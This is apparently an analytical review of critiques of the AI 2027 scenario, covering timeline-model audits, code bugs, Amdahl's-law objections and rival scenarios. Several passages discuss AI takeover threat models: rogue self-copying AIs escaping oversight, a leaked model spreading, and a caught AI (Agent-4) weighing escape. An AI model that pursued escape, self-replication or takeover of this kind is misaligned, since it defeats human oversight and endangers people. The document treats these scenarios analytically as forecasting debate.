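To illustrate the effect on dates with invented numbers, suppose that superhuman AI arrives in 2027 if nothing goes wrong, and that a crash delays it by one year, unrest by two and a war by four.

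| Shocks | Chance | Arrival | Chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 2027 | 34.3% |
| Crash | 14.7% | 2028 | 49.0% |
| Unrest | 14.7% | 2029 | 63.7% |
| Crash and unrest | 6.3% | 2030 | 70.0% |
| War | 14.7% | 2031 | 84.7% |
| War and crash | 6.3% | 2032 | 91.0% |
| War and unrest | 6.3% | 2033 | 97.3% |
| All three | 2.7% | 2034 | 100% |

The quiet world is more than twice as likely as any other single row, so an author who wants to tell the most likely story leaves out every shock. The modal year is 2027, but the quiet world has only about a one-in-three chance, and the median year is 2029. An author can therefore write about 2027 and expect a later date without contradiction, as long as readers know whether they are reading about the mode or the median. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one, meaning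 that events would move more slowly about four times out of five.

The reply is correct about Yitzi's story as a whole, but the shocks are probably not independent. A war over Taiwan would very likely crash the markets. In the extreme case, where the three shocks always happen together or not at all, the chance of at least one falls from 66% to 30% and the chance of all three rises from 2.7% to 30%. Yitzi's combination would then be much less far-fetched, and shocks would put less distance between the median and the mode.

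Yitzi also didn't need all three, because the destroyed factory causes most of the delay. Azeem Azhar, a technology writer, calculated that tariffs could raise the cost of an advanced AI data centre by 15–17%. Kokotajlo and colleagues replied that the computation behind the largest AI grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% increase in cost sets progress back by about six weeks, while four years without any growth would leave the largest AI with 256 times less computation than the trend implies. A rival scenario with only the war would be more likely than Yitzi's and would challenge the 2027 date nearly as much.

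Yitzi describes the differences as primarily political, but the story also makes a technical change. A Chinese AI called A1 becomes somewhat better than its company's best human researcher, but its copies think too much alike. Thousands of them are therefore worth about ten very fast colleagues, and research speeds up only threefold. Without this limit, the copies might find algorithms efficient enough to make up for the shortage of chips. The authors' reply about shocks doesn't address this change. It is arguably the more serious disagreement, because *AI 2027* depends on large numbers of automated researchers producing very fast progress.

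### Defenders who also have powerful AI

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) attacked one premise of the race ending rather than the scenario's dates. He argued that in the scenario, the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly where it is today. But the scenario also includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029, and people with medicine that good should be able to resist a biological attack in 2030.

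Buterin suggests several defences against the attack. Better ventilation and ultraviolet light might cut the spread of airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and modest improvements to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut spread 18-fold, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. He says this would stop even measles, but that is true only near the top of his range. One person with measles typically infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so a tenfold cut would still leave each case causing more than one new case. Sensors that recognise unfamiliar viruses would also make it hard for the scenario's weapons to reach nearly everyone unnoticed.

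He doesn't claim that people would come through such an attack well. His argument is about deterrence, because an AI that already has great power may not risk an attack that could partly fail. He also names three conditions for the defences to work:

- Local authorities run physical security, and the leading AI doesn't control them all.
- The leading AI can't hack every defence at once.
- It can't persuade people that defending themselves is unnecessary.

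Buterin is more hopeful than many people about securing software and resisting persuasion. He expects software to favour defenders eventually, because developers with excellent AI could find flaws in their code before releasing it. He wants people to have a locally run AI that is loyal to them and helps protect them from persuasion. It could be useful even if it were somewhat less intelligent than the persuader.

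The first condition is the hardest to meet in *AI 2027*. Buterin writes that if the strongest AI can cover the land with factories, the second-strongest can install some lamps and filters. In the race ending, however, the American and Chinese AIs have a joint successor, so the defenders' best AI is working against them and would probably be running the factories that make the filters.

Lifland's argument that takeover doesn't depend on the biological weapon also applies here. The team places the point of no return in late 2027, before the medical advances that Buterin relies on. Kokotajlo and colleagues had already said in April 2025 that their overall forecast would stay the same if AI turned out to be bad at manipulating people.

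This argument is again a better defence of the scenario's loss of control than of its extinction. It also depends on one project getting far ahead, which Buterin wants to prevent. If several independent AIs stay close to the frontier, the defenders he has in mind can use them. He therefore favours spreading AI capabilities more widely, and he thinks that racing to beat China and opposing all open models are riskier than many safety advocates believe. He still wants to slow down superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on advanced hardware.

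His criticism also applies to the happier ending, where the government concentrates computing power in OpenBrain and humanity's survival depends on a single project staying aligned. Plan A, published a year later, keeps several companies at a similar level, which is closer to what he wanted.

Buterin's essay makes an argument about one premise but doesn't offer its own dated story. Writing one would be a useful test, because the writer would have to say who orders the sensors, which AI designs them, and whether enough buildings have them before the leading AI can interfere.

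### Copies that escape

The *Rogue Replication Timeline* describes capable AI spreading widely, with much more troubling results. It diverges from *AI 2027* in mid-2026, when somebody releases an open model that can copy itself across rented computers and earn enough to cover its costs. Its author expects about 100,000 rogue AIs, meaning self-copying AIs outside human oversight, by November 2026. In this forecast, about 70% of them just earn money, 20% wage cyberwarfare for governments, 7% have miscellaneous goals, and 3%, or about 3,000, aim to do harm.

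The most advanced models then spread too. After China steals OpenBrain's Agent-2 in February 2027, the United States lets Agent-2 carry out cyberattacks on its own. Some copies rent computers from commercial providers. One provider notices, extracts the model and sells access to it rather than report the discovery, which would probably mean losing the equipment without compensation. Within a month, anyone with enough computing power can run Agent-2. OpenBrain now has little reason to keep it secret and releases it in April.

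The leak scenario is a good criticism of *AI 2027*, where the most important models stay inside a few organisations unless a government steals them. Each decision behind the leak has an ordinary motive. Unexpectedly, more leaks lead to a less lopsided ending. Constant trouble from rogue AIs gives governments a reason to cooperate, other companies catch up to within two months of OpenBrain, and the world eventually settles into two balanced halves under superintelligences bound by a treaty.

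The growth from one leaked model to a huge population of rogue AIs looks doubtful. The provider notices Agent-2 because it needs so much memory and computing power, yet soon afterwards there are about a million rogue AIs, most of them running Agent-2. The author has a separate forecast of their numbers and told a commenter that AIs at Agent-2's level could never exceed a few million. A critic should start with that forecast and ask how many suitable chips the rogue AIs could rent while governments were looking for them.

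Another commenter thought OpenBrain would use Agent-2 to check whether the first open model was dangerous, then lobby to ban such models and perhaps have their computing power confiscated. That could prevent the first wave of rogues, but not necessarily the later leak, since Agent-2 escapes through the government's own operations. The scenario in effect contains two routes to the same problem, which makes it more robust than its opening suggests.

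### Playing the scenario out

In a tabletop exercise, players create a rival scenario as they go. The organisers describe a starting position and give each player a role, such as the American government, the Chinese government, an AI company or an AI. Each player says what their actor does next, the organisers work out the consequences, and play continues from there.

Assigning a player to each side is a good way to find characters who are too passive. An author who decides what everyone does may let one side wait while the other acts, but a player representing the waiting side will usually object. Wei Dai, a reader of *AI 2027*, found a possible case in its slowdown ending. Agent-4 ought to realise that people have caught it, yet it does little while they lock the shared memory that its copies use to coordinate. Somebody playing Agent-4 would surely try to respond.

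Kokotajlo called this a good objection that he had already considered. He kept the story because Agent-4 might be much better at research than at company politics, and because the committee might act before Agent-4 could find out. An escape attempt would also have been very risky for Agent-4. These explanations are plausible, but a game would test them better than more comments would, since the person playing Agent-4 could look for a way out while the committee tried to keep its plans secret.

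The AI Futures Project ran about 25 such exercises while working on *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the scenario by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and started over many times. They say they weren't aiming for any particular ending. Exercises suit this method because a player can take the story somewhere its author would not have chosen. But the games, the redrafting and the reviewers all influenced the same text, so a finished scenario is a poor record of what the games changed. A log of each game's starting point, the players' unexpected moves and any later revisions would be more informative.

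Twenty-five games are enough to reveal common problems but not to estimate the odds of rare ones. Even if the games were independent, an event with a 10% chance in each would be absent from all 25 about 7% of the time (0.9²⁵), and games that share organisers and a starting point are not fully independent. The organisers also decide whether a hacking attempt works or how much a new algorithm speeds up research, so players can't easily challenge the technical assumptions that many critics dispute.

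Choosing the players raises the same problem that Team B had. If American AI forecasters play the Chinese leaders, the game shows what American AI forecasters expect those leaders to do. After the launch, Kokotajlo and colleagues planned more games and invited people who work on AI policy to join. The AI Futures Project also offers to run the exercise for others or let them run it themselves. An independent group could accept that offer and choose its own players and organisers, including specialists in Chinese politics and people who expect AI to progress slowly, then publish the games that ended differently from *AI 2027*.

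## Checking the numbers behind AI 2027

Critics can also audit the calculations behind a scenario by reading the model and its code, rerunning it with different inputs, and checking whether it does what its makers said. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025) is a detailed audit of this kind. It covers only one of the scenario's five research supplements, the forecast of when AI companies will have a superhuman coder. The forecast's code is about 300 lines long. titotal is a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI. Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it in June 2025, and the AI Futures Project replied claim by claim that December.

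### Two ways to date a superhuman coder

Both of the forecast's methods use time horizons. An AI's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measured these horizons on software tasks. It found that they had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and about twice as fast from 2024.

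The simpler method, time horizon extension, has five steps.

1. Start from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of the best AI in early 2025.
2. Choose the horizon at which an AI would count as a superhuman coder. The two main forecasters disagreed widely. Nikola Jurkovic chose 1.5 months of work and Lifland chose ten years.
3. Project how fast the horizon grows. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling takes less time than the last and a 10% chance that each takes more. Otherwise the doublings are steady.
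4. Add a few months for making the AI fast and cheap.
5. Shorten the result, because AIs will speed up AI research along the way.

The forecasters give ranges for most of these numbers, and the computer draws from the ranges many times to produce a spread of dates.

AI 2027 favors a more complicated method called benchmarks and gaps. It first estimates when AIs will match the best human's score on RE-Bench, a METR test of machine learning research tasks. From that date, it extends time horizons until AIs can handle coding projects that take people weeks and come with clear instructions and automatic tests. It then adds a delay for each way real work is harder, such as more complex code. By titotal's count, the median estimates come to about 18 months for the time horizon step and 24.5 months for the delays, before any speed-up from AI.

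### A curve that reaches infinity

Most of the argument is about the third step of the simpler method. Call the length of the first doubling d, and suppose each later doubling takes a fraction r less time than the one before. The first n doublings then take

d + d(1 − r) + d(1 − r)² + … + d(1 − r)ⁿ⁻¹ = d × (1 − (1 − r)ⁿ) / r.

As n grows, (1 − r)ⁿ shrinks towards zero, so infinitely many doublings fit into d/r months. The forecast used a median of 4.5 months for d and fixed r at 0.1, as the AI Futures Project confirms in its reply. With these values, the time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, or around the end of 2028 counting from April 2025.

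The forecast's write-up described this curve in words, and titotal derived the equation. With these values, the horizon after t months is

H(t) = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.6.

When titotal used the model to calculate the time horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number. That alone does not invalidate the model, since the simulation stops once an AI reaches the threshold for a superhuman coder. But the curve behaves oddly well before it stops producing real numbers. The table below leaves out the speed-up from AI research and counts a working year as 2,000 hours.

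| Horizon to reach, starting from 15 minutes | Doublings needed | Months if each doubling is 10% shorter | Months if doublings are steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.5 months of work (Jurkovic's bar) | 10 | 29 | 45 |
| 10 years of work (Lifland's bar) | 16 | 37 | 73 |
| 1,000 years of work | 23 | 41 | 103 |
| Infinite | no limit | 45 | never |

Lifland's threshold is 80 times higher than Jurkovic's. AIs reach it only eight months later if each doubling takes less time than the last, but more than two years later if the doubling time stays constant.

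Peter Johnson's main objection was that the starting point matters just as little. Suppose AIs in 2025 could do only tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds, 60 billion times shorter than 15 minutes. They would need about 36 extra doublings, which would take 13 years at a steady rate. On the curve with shortening doubling times, those doublings delay reaching Lifland's bar by eight months.

A Reddit user ran the whole simulation with a starting time horizon of 15 nanoseconds. According to titotal, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The median moved because the horizon's doubling time stays constant or lengthens in more than half of the simulated futures. Johnson worried that the other futures reach a superhuman coder early whatever the inputs, so they almost determine the median by themselves for any realistic starting horizon.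 Lifland first replied that 2027 and 2035 are very different medians, but later agreed that the model behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low.

The AI Futures Project's considered reply is that this test shouldn't change one number alone. If doublings get easier as AIs become more capable, a much weaker AI should start with much longer doublings, so the test should shift the whole curve to a later date. This answers the nanosecond case well, because shifting the curve would put the 15-nanosecond AI about 160 years behind the 15-minute one.

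But the forecast still depends just as much on d and r. The 80% range for d, from 2.5 to 9 months, puts the infinite point anywhere from 25 to 90 months away. The forecast gave no range for r. If doublings shorten by 5% each time, AIs reach Lifland's bar after 51 months, and if they shorten by 15%, after 28. titotal called it crazy to leave out uncertainty about such an influential number. Lifland had tried varying r and thought the effect was small, but he included a range in a May 2025 update.

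titotal also wanted a range for the starting horizon. Lifland found that plausible but doubted that it would change much, and he was right. If the true figure were half as long, AIs would need one more doubling, which takes a few months.

### Why doublings might get shorter

One argument for the forecast's strange curve was that AI companies now release their models sooner after training them. According to rumour, GPT-4 came out seven months after its main training run, while Grok 3 took about a month. titotal showed that this counts against the curve, because the shorter delay means progress was slower than the release dates suggest. If two models with those delays came out a year apart, their training ended 18 months apart. Lifland accepted this and removed the argument.

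Another reason given for shortening doubling times was the faster growth since 2024. titotal replied that this could be a blip, or a switch to a faster but steady pace. Johnson added that the model already assumes AIs are speeding up AI research, which could explain the recent growth by itself, so using the same growth to justify shortening doubling times counts it twice. Lifland maintains that these are separate effects, but he now agrees that the recent data are weak evidence for shortening doubling times and relies on conceptual arguments.

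In one of those arguments, from the AI Futures Project's reply, Lifland argues that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly takes more specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly takes more skill at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills, he argues, improves at all long tasks at once. titotal doubts this for language models, because they learn from examples and there are far more tutorials for a week's work than for a year's.

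The other argument comes from METR's paper. If an AI can do everything an expert can with at least 80% reliability, there is no length of task at which it falls below 80%, so its time horizon is infinite. A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so growth has to speed up at some point if such an AI is ever to exist. titotal found an infinite horizon absurd because it seems to describe a task that takes a person forever. Lifland replied that the measure is relative to people. An AI attempting a thousand-year task is allowed a thousand years and a matching share of computing power, so it only has to match the human.

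Lifland has the stronger argument here, but horizons that eventually become infinite could still double steadily for years and shoot up only when AIs are nearly as good as people at everything. He admits this is conceivable. Without looking at what his answers implied for the model, he estimated that each doubling gets about 7% easier between hours and weeks, and about 30% easier between weeks and years. By these intuitive estimates, the model's curve bends too early and then not sharply enough. He kept it because he found no equally simple curve that fitted better.

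titotal later pressed him on the far end of the curve. There, an AI goes from 1,000-year tasks to 10,000-year tasks in about five weeks, before counting any help from AI researchers. Companies can't add much computing power or data in five weeks, so it is unclear what would cause the improvement. The objection doesn't touch Jurkovic's bar, which AIs reach long before then, but it is a good reason to distrust the curve's steepest part.

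Despite these criticisms, Lifland now thinks the forecast should have put the chance of shortening doublings above 45%. This is the audit's clearest case of an author rejecting a criticism outright.

### Running the model backwards

A model of progress should also produce plausible values for past years. titotal ran the last step, the speed-up from AI research, backwards from 2025 and found that it made overall progress 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022. Jurkovic had guessed that AI tools sped up progress in algorithms by 3–30%. The model's multiplier for 2022 was below one, which would mean that AI tools slowed research that year.

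Lifland found that this came from a bug. His median estimates were that AI already made algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast, and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast. He had meant to interpolate the gain, from 0.1 to 7.5, but the code interpolated the total. Halfway to a superhuman coder, the code gave a speed of

√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06,

when he had intended

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

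Fixing this moved the model's median date nine months later, the largest shift from any of titotal's corrections. With Johnson's criticisms and some smaller fixes also included, the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%, according to the AI Futures Project.

titotal had also found that the shortening curve fitted METR's past measurements badly once the speed-up was included. The repaired version fits much better, which Lifland puts down mostly to luck, since nobody had checked before publication. The steady curve now fits the earliest measurements worse. He adds that nobody should lean too hard on such fits, because METR's series joins three sets of tasks and has few points. That is reasonable. But the backward run was worth doing even without good measurements, because anyone can see that a multiplier below one is wrong, and the forecast's reviewers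 had missed it.

### The graph in the scenario

Most readers saw a graph in *AI 2027* of time horizons rising steeply to a superhuman coder in early 2027, but never saw the code. Alexander and Kokotajlo later shared versions of the graph that included newly released models. They said the new points seemed to support the forecast, though Kokotajlo thought it was "way too early to call".

The curve in the graph did not come from the simulation. titotal noticed that each doubling got 15% easier in the caption but 10% easier in the model. The graph also left out the two earliest AI models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, which made the fit look better, and put Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of the correct 15. Lifland compared the curve with simulated runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027, as the story does, and agreed that it did not represent them. The group later found that its code had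 also applied the 15% to the wrong quantity. It apologised and published a revised graph showing real simulated runs.

The AI Futures Project still thinks titotal exaggerates the problem. The published curve was higher in 2025 than a typical simulated run, so new models that matched the curve were ahead of the actual forecast, and the graph understated the case for early dates. The group is right about the direction of the error. But people used the graph to judge whether the forecast matched reality, and it couldn't show that because the forecast had not produced the curve.

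### A benchmark the simulation did not use

When critics attacked the time horizon curve, the authors could point out that they preferred the "benchmarks and gaps" method, which titotal thinks is worse in many ways.

It begins by fitting a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off, to past scores on RE-Bench. The score at time t is

S(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))),

where L is the ceiling, m is the midpoint and k sets the steepness. Long before the midpoint, this is almost the same as the exponential L × e^(k(t − m)). A high ceiling with a late midpoint then gives the same scores as a lower ceiling with an earlier one, so early scores can't reveal where the curve will level off. When titotal let a computer choose the ceiling, the answer was that AIs had nearly reached it already.

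The authors instead set the ceiling at 2.0, a third above their estimate of the best human score, 1.5. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* reports that, with this ceiling, AIs would match the best human "some time in 2026". The authors tried ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and wrote that the exact value made little difference. titotal pointed out that any ceiling below 1.5 would mean AIs never match the best human. Lifland clarified the sentence but defended the choice. He argued that reference solutions to the tasks already score 1.0, so a fitted curve that levels off around 0.5 has to be wrong. He was right on this point, since a reasonable guess at the ceiling is better than a fitted value that is known to be too low.

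More seriously, the simulation never used the curve. Each forecaster entered a range of dates by hand. The curve gave early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031 and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026. titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologised after learning that the ranges were in a table in the write-up, but still thought most readers would assume the simulation used the curve. The AI Futures Project added a sentence describing the dates as "informed by but not only derived from" the curve.

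Lifland stands by adjusting trends by hand, but he conceded that the RE-Bench step had little point. The step was partly left over from a version the group wrote before METR published its time horizons, and the group had been short of time. He also agreed that shortening the doubling time after this step made little sense in futures where it is supposed to stay constant.

### Six curves through eleven points

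titotal's broadest criticism is that the data are too thin to choose between very different futures, and fixing all these faults would not answer it. titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to the 11 points in METR's series. The curves are almost indistinguishable over the past, but by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal drew six curves in all, each with a plausible story behind it, and endorsed none.

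| Story behind the curve | Reaches Jurkovic's bar | Reaches Lifland's bar |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter than the last | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s shortening curve with Jurkovic's median values | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Steady doubling at the pace of 2024–25 | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually and never becomes infinite | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Steady doubling at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
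| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The two fastest have already failed if the 80% horizon was about three hours in mid-2026, as a commenter on Ngo's essay said. The AI Futures Project liked this part of the critique and said it would have suited the group's own blog.

titotal and Lifland disagree about how to build a model with so little data. titotal thinks it should stay simple, and approves of METR's decision not to fit anything more elaborate than steady doubling. Lifland wants to include every factor that seems important, even if he has to guess its size, because if he left one out, he would adjust the answer for it anyway and nobody else could see how.

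Lifland's approach does make his reasoning easier to criticise, as this audit shows. But each guessed number also gives a forecaster another chance to arrive at a date they already believed in, and Lifland has admitted he probably did some of this without meaning to. A third forecast in the same supplement, by the company FutureSearch, had a median of 2032. People using the same framework could differ by about five years, so the date depended heavily on who chose the numbers.

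### How far the models shaped the story

How much these faults weaken *AI 2027* depends on what the timeline model was for. Some readers assumed that the authors had built the models first and then based the story on the results. Others concluded that the models had not influenced the story at all.

Kokotajlo went over the history with Lifland and rejected both versions. The team worked on the story and the supplements at the same time for months. They set the story in 2027 because that was then Kokotajlo's median for AGI, which he based on general arguments and a crude, "handwavy" predecessor of the benchmarks and gaps model. The finished timeline model helped push his median to 2028. The team considered setting the story a year later but decided against it because the change would have taken a lot of work without affecting the implications. Kokotajlo says they would have rewritten the story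 if the model had made 2027 look implausible.

Other supplements affected the story more directly. The team copied the computing forecast into it and used an early draft of the supplement on AI goals to decide what the AIs want.

So the timeline model was mainly a check on a date the authors had already chosen. Because the date did not come from the faulty curve, the audit does less to undermine it. But the model also gave the date only limited support, since a curve that produces early dates from almost any starting point was unlikely to contradict it. Defenders who cited the length of the supplements as a reason to take 2027 seriously were therefore relying on the authors' judgment more than they may have realised.

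Lifland hesitated to add a prominent warning, partly because he feared that some readers would then dismiss the forecast altogether, though he suspected himself of motivated reasoning. The write-up now states that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. It should have said so plainly from the start, because readers are entitled to dismiss a forecast based on how it was made.

### Was the model bad?

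People also argued about the word "bad" in titotal's title. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi thanked titotal and praised them for engaging seriously and in detail, sharing their code, and giving the authors a chance to respond. But a commenter on the LessWrong copy of Zvi's post wrote that the critique's title made sense only if titotal wanted to lower *AI 2027*'s prestige among people who read no further.

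The AI Futures Project admits to "important limitations and a few outright errors" but denies that they make its model a bad one. It says that corrections of this size are normal in a young field. For example, some key numbers in an earlier takeoff model by the researcher Tom Davidson seem to have been badly wrong, and fixing them would bring its median date for transformative AI forward from about 2040 to about 2030. This is a fair defence of the authors' competence but a weaker defence of the forecast, because if errors of several years are normal, people should trust all such models less.

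Lifland's main defence is that people can't avoid relying on some view of when AGI will arrive. Someone deciding whether to go to law school is betting on a timeline, whether or not they state a probability. He would rather use a flawed model plus judgment than judgment alone. Ben West, commenting under titotal's critique, pressed the same point by asking which less shoddy model people should use if this one is too shoddy to base life decisions on.

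*The practical value of flawed models*, written in response to titotal, describes one such use. Its author had tried the simulation before the critique appeared, found the shortening curve suspicious, and set that curve's probability to about zero. Anyone can usefully do this with a public model. Lifland reports that without the shortening curve, his updated model still gives more than a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027.

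Other commenters replied that a bad model can be worse than none. One cited the economist Paul Samuelson's forecasts that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one. Another example was *Growth in a Time of Debt*, an economics paper that politicians used to justify austerity in the 2010s before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it. In both cases the numbers made people more confident than the evidence justified. Gregory Lewis suggested using many different models, including ones in which progress stalls, and giving little weight to *AI 2027*'s model. titotal recommends plans that work under extreme uncertainty. Lifland mostly agrees, but points out that choosing such plans requires some idea of which futures are likely, and that titotal never says how likely AGI by 2030 is.

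Whether the errors matter depends on the decision. Suppose a degree is worth twice what it costs, but nothing if superhuman coders arrive before the student graduates. The student should enrol if the chance of their arriving by then is below 50%. If correcting the model lowered that chance from 55% to 30%, the decision would reverse, so titotal was right to worry about people planning their lives around the original figures. A government that would start preparing at a 10% chance should prepare in either case.

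### The model of December 2025

The AI Futures Model, which the group released in December 2025, replaces both methods with a single one. It drops RE-Bench and starts its simulation in 2012, so every run includes past years. It also models in more detail how AIs speed up research, and it allows for diminishing returns, meaning that each further improvement takes more effort than the last. Readers can change the inputs in a web app. These changes address the unused benchmark and the impossible backward run, and they make the next audit much easier.

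The model still includes the disputed curve, and in the median case each doubling is now 8% easier than the one before. A commenter under titotal's critique used the web app to make the doublings equally hard, which moved the date for an AI that automates coding to 2042. So the shape of this curve still determines whether the model gives an early or late date. When AXRP released its interview with Lifland in August 2026, the topics still included when time horizons become infinite.

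titotal had not studied the new model closely by January 2026, but wanted to see more evidence that it matches real data. In titotal's view, METR's steady curve had held up for nearly a year and the shortening curve had not. The three-hour horizon of mid-2026 doesn't settle the matter. Steady doubling every 4.5 months from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives about three hours by then, and the original shortening curve gives about four and a half. With so few measurements, that is a small difference.

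Some of titotal's readers thought the shape of the curve was the wrong thing to argue about. METR's tasks are mostly well-defined ones that a computer can mark, so an AI might do year-long tasks of that kind and still struggle with open-ended research. Greenblatt, who later co-wrote Plan A, answered that the forecast makes some allowance for this, though perhaps not enough. If the allowance is too small, even a perfect forecast of time horizons would give the wrong date for a superhuman coder.

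More data will be of limited help in showing whether doubling times are shrinking or steady. METR's tasks take people 30 hours at most, which is about seven doublings from 15 minutes. If the first doubling takes five months and each later one is 8% shorter, seven doublings take about 28 months. Seven steady doublings of four months each take almost the same time. To tell the two patterns apart, researchers would have to measure the length of each doubling accurately or pay people to work on test tasks for months. By Jurkovic's threshold, an AI that reliably did 1.5 months of such work would already be close to a superhuman coder.

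## Point-by-point rebuttals

Lifland and titotal could settle much of their argument by rerunning the code. Nobody can rerun a claim about Chinese politics or the patience of investors, so authors have to answer most objections in words. In a structured rebuttal, they take a critic's objections one by one and say which they accept. To help a reader who hasn't picked a side, they need to do four things:

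1. State each objection in terms the critic would accept, so that they don't refute something nobody believes.
2. Separate misreading from disagreement. A critic who has misread the text needs a correction, but one who disagrees needs an argument.
3. Answer the strongest form of the objection, even if the critic put it badly.
4. Record what they concede, and whether they will change anything.

Misreading and disagreement are easy to confuse because critics often describe a plan by what they expect it to cause. A critic who calls a licensing scheme a ban may have missed the part about licences, or may expect regulators never to issue any.

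A few weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo and colleagues answered about ten critics in a single post. Apart from Yitzi's rival scenario and Johnson's attack on the timeline model, the hardest objections came from Steve Newman, Max Harms, Anton Leicht and Wei Dai.

### Steve Newman and the slowest step

In *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*, Newman criticised the takeoff forecast. The AI 2027 team had estimated how long human researchers would need for each step towards superintelligence without AI or extra computing power, and then how much AI would speed up each step. The table uses the median figures from Newman's summary, and its last column shows the time divided by the speed-up.

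| Step | Human researchers alone | Speed-up when the step begins | Time at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 times | 8 months |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | 9 months |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 times | 5 months |

A superhuman AI researcher does the best human researcher's job faster and is cheap enough to run in many copies. Because the speed-up keeps growing during each step, the team expects over a century of work to take about a year.

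Speed-ups that large are fragile. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, gives the overall speed-up when a share p of some work runs s times faster and the rest doesn't speed up at all:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose 95% of research work runs 250 times faster and 5% stays at its old pace. Research as a whole then runs 1 / (0.05 + 0.0038) times faster, or about 19 times. Making the 95% infinitely fast would raise that only to 20. Even if just 0.4% of the work stayed at its old pace, the overall speed-up would fall by half, to about 125 times. With a 19-fold speed-up, the last step in the table takes five years instead of five months.

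Newman expected some of the work to remain slow because, besides designing experiments, people making an AI also collect and clean data, manage training runs, and judge answers to questions that have no clear right answer. The team had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that an AI that was bad at running experiments but superb at choosing them could still more than double the pace of research, even if running them took half of researchers' time. Newman thought this argument worked for two activities, but not for a long list of very different ones, and not for speed-ups of hundreds of times.

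Kokotajlo and colleagues answered by endorsing a comment from Ryan Greenblatt, who was not yet one of the group's authors. Greenblatt pointed out that, by definition, the milestones leave no part of the work slow. An AI counts as a superhuman AI researcher only if it beats human researchers at everything that would otherwise hold up the work. He compared this to pure mathematics, which needs no experiments. If someone copied the 1,000 best mathematicians a billion times each and ran the copies at 1,000 times human speed, he would expect progress to be more than 1,000 times faster. No task would stay slow, since the copies could do whatever the originals could. Even at tasks where AIs were only as good as people, they would work many times faster.

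Newman accepted this in *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*. He explained that he had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, and he withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress after each milestone. But he noticed that if a superhuman AI researcher must by definition be better than people at nearly everything, it will probably take longer to build, and people must build it without its help. So his objection is still a reason to expect later dates, though not a slower takeoff once the milestone arrives.

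### What Greenblatt left open

As Greenblatt himself said, AI researchers need chips for their experiments, while mathematicians can work without a laboratory. He called this the important question, and he thinks an argument for a slow takeoff has to be about computing power.

As a rough calculation, suppose researchers now spend 5% of their time waiting for experiments to run, and the supply of chips stays fixed. Even if all other work took no time, a 250-fold speed-up would require them to learn 12.5 times as much from each hour of chip time. If they now spend half their time waiting, they would have to learn 125 times as much.

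Greenblatt thinks gains of about that size are possible. He guesses that the median employee at an AI company is ten times worse than the best one at getting results from a given amount of computing. By simple extrapolation, an AI that was ahead of the best employee by twice that gap would be 100 times better than that employee. He finds this reasonable because he sees no sign of the gains shrinking within the human range. But he is extrapolating from a guess to abilities well beyond those of any human researcher.

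A commenter on Newman's follow-up made a different argument. A company with OpenAI's chips but only 300 mediocre researchers, who thought 100 times more slowly than ordinary ones, would surely progress much more slowly, so the commenter reasoned that fast, brilliant researchers should progress much faster. But the comparison isn't symmetrical, because the slow researchers would leave most of the chips idle, while fast ones could at most use all of them. Newman replied that he was less worried about thinking and coding than about activities nobody had listed.

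Some of those activities are physical. One reader pointed out that chips, cables and power supplies fail constantly during large training runs, and technicians have to replace them by hand. An AI that was better than every human researcher at desk work could still be delayed by these repairs.

Further down the thread, Greenblatt wrote that the speed-ups in *AI 2027* seemed too high and the human-only times somewhat too long. On balance, he expected a somewhat slower takeoff than the forecast did, with a substantial chance of a much slower one. Kokotajlo and colleagues linked to the thread but quoted only his case against Newman. They should have included his own estimate, because someone who read only their post would think he agreed with them.

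The team conceded more in the comments than in its post. Newman had cited Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. One of the scenario's authors thought it reasonable to suspect that the forecast underestimated how long things would take, as plans often do. Lifland gave the law little weight. His median date for AGI had moved from around 2060 to about 2031 in three years, so allowing for extra delay would have made his older forecasts worse. But he admitted that the supplement barely justified the last step, from AI that is superb at AI research to AI that is superintelligent at everything, because the team "didn't get around to it". By Newman's figures, that step accounts for 95 of the 117 years.

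### Harms on the single leading company

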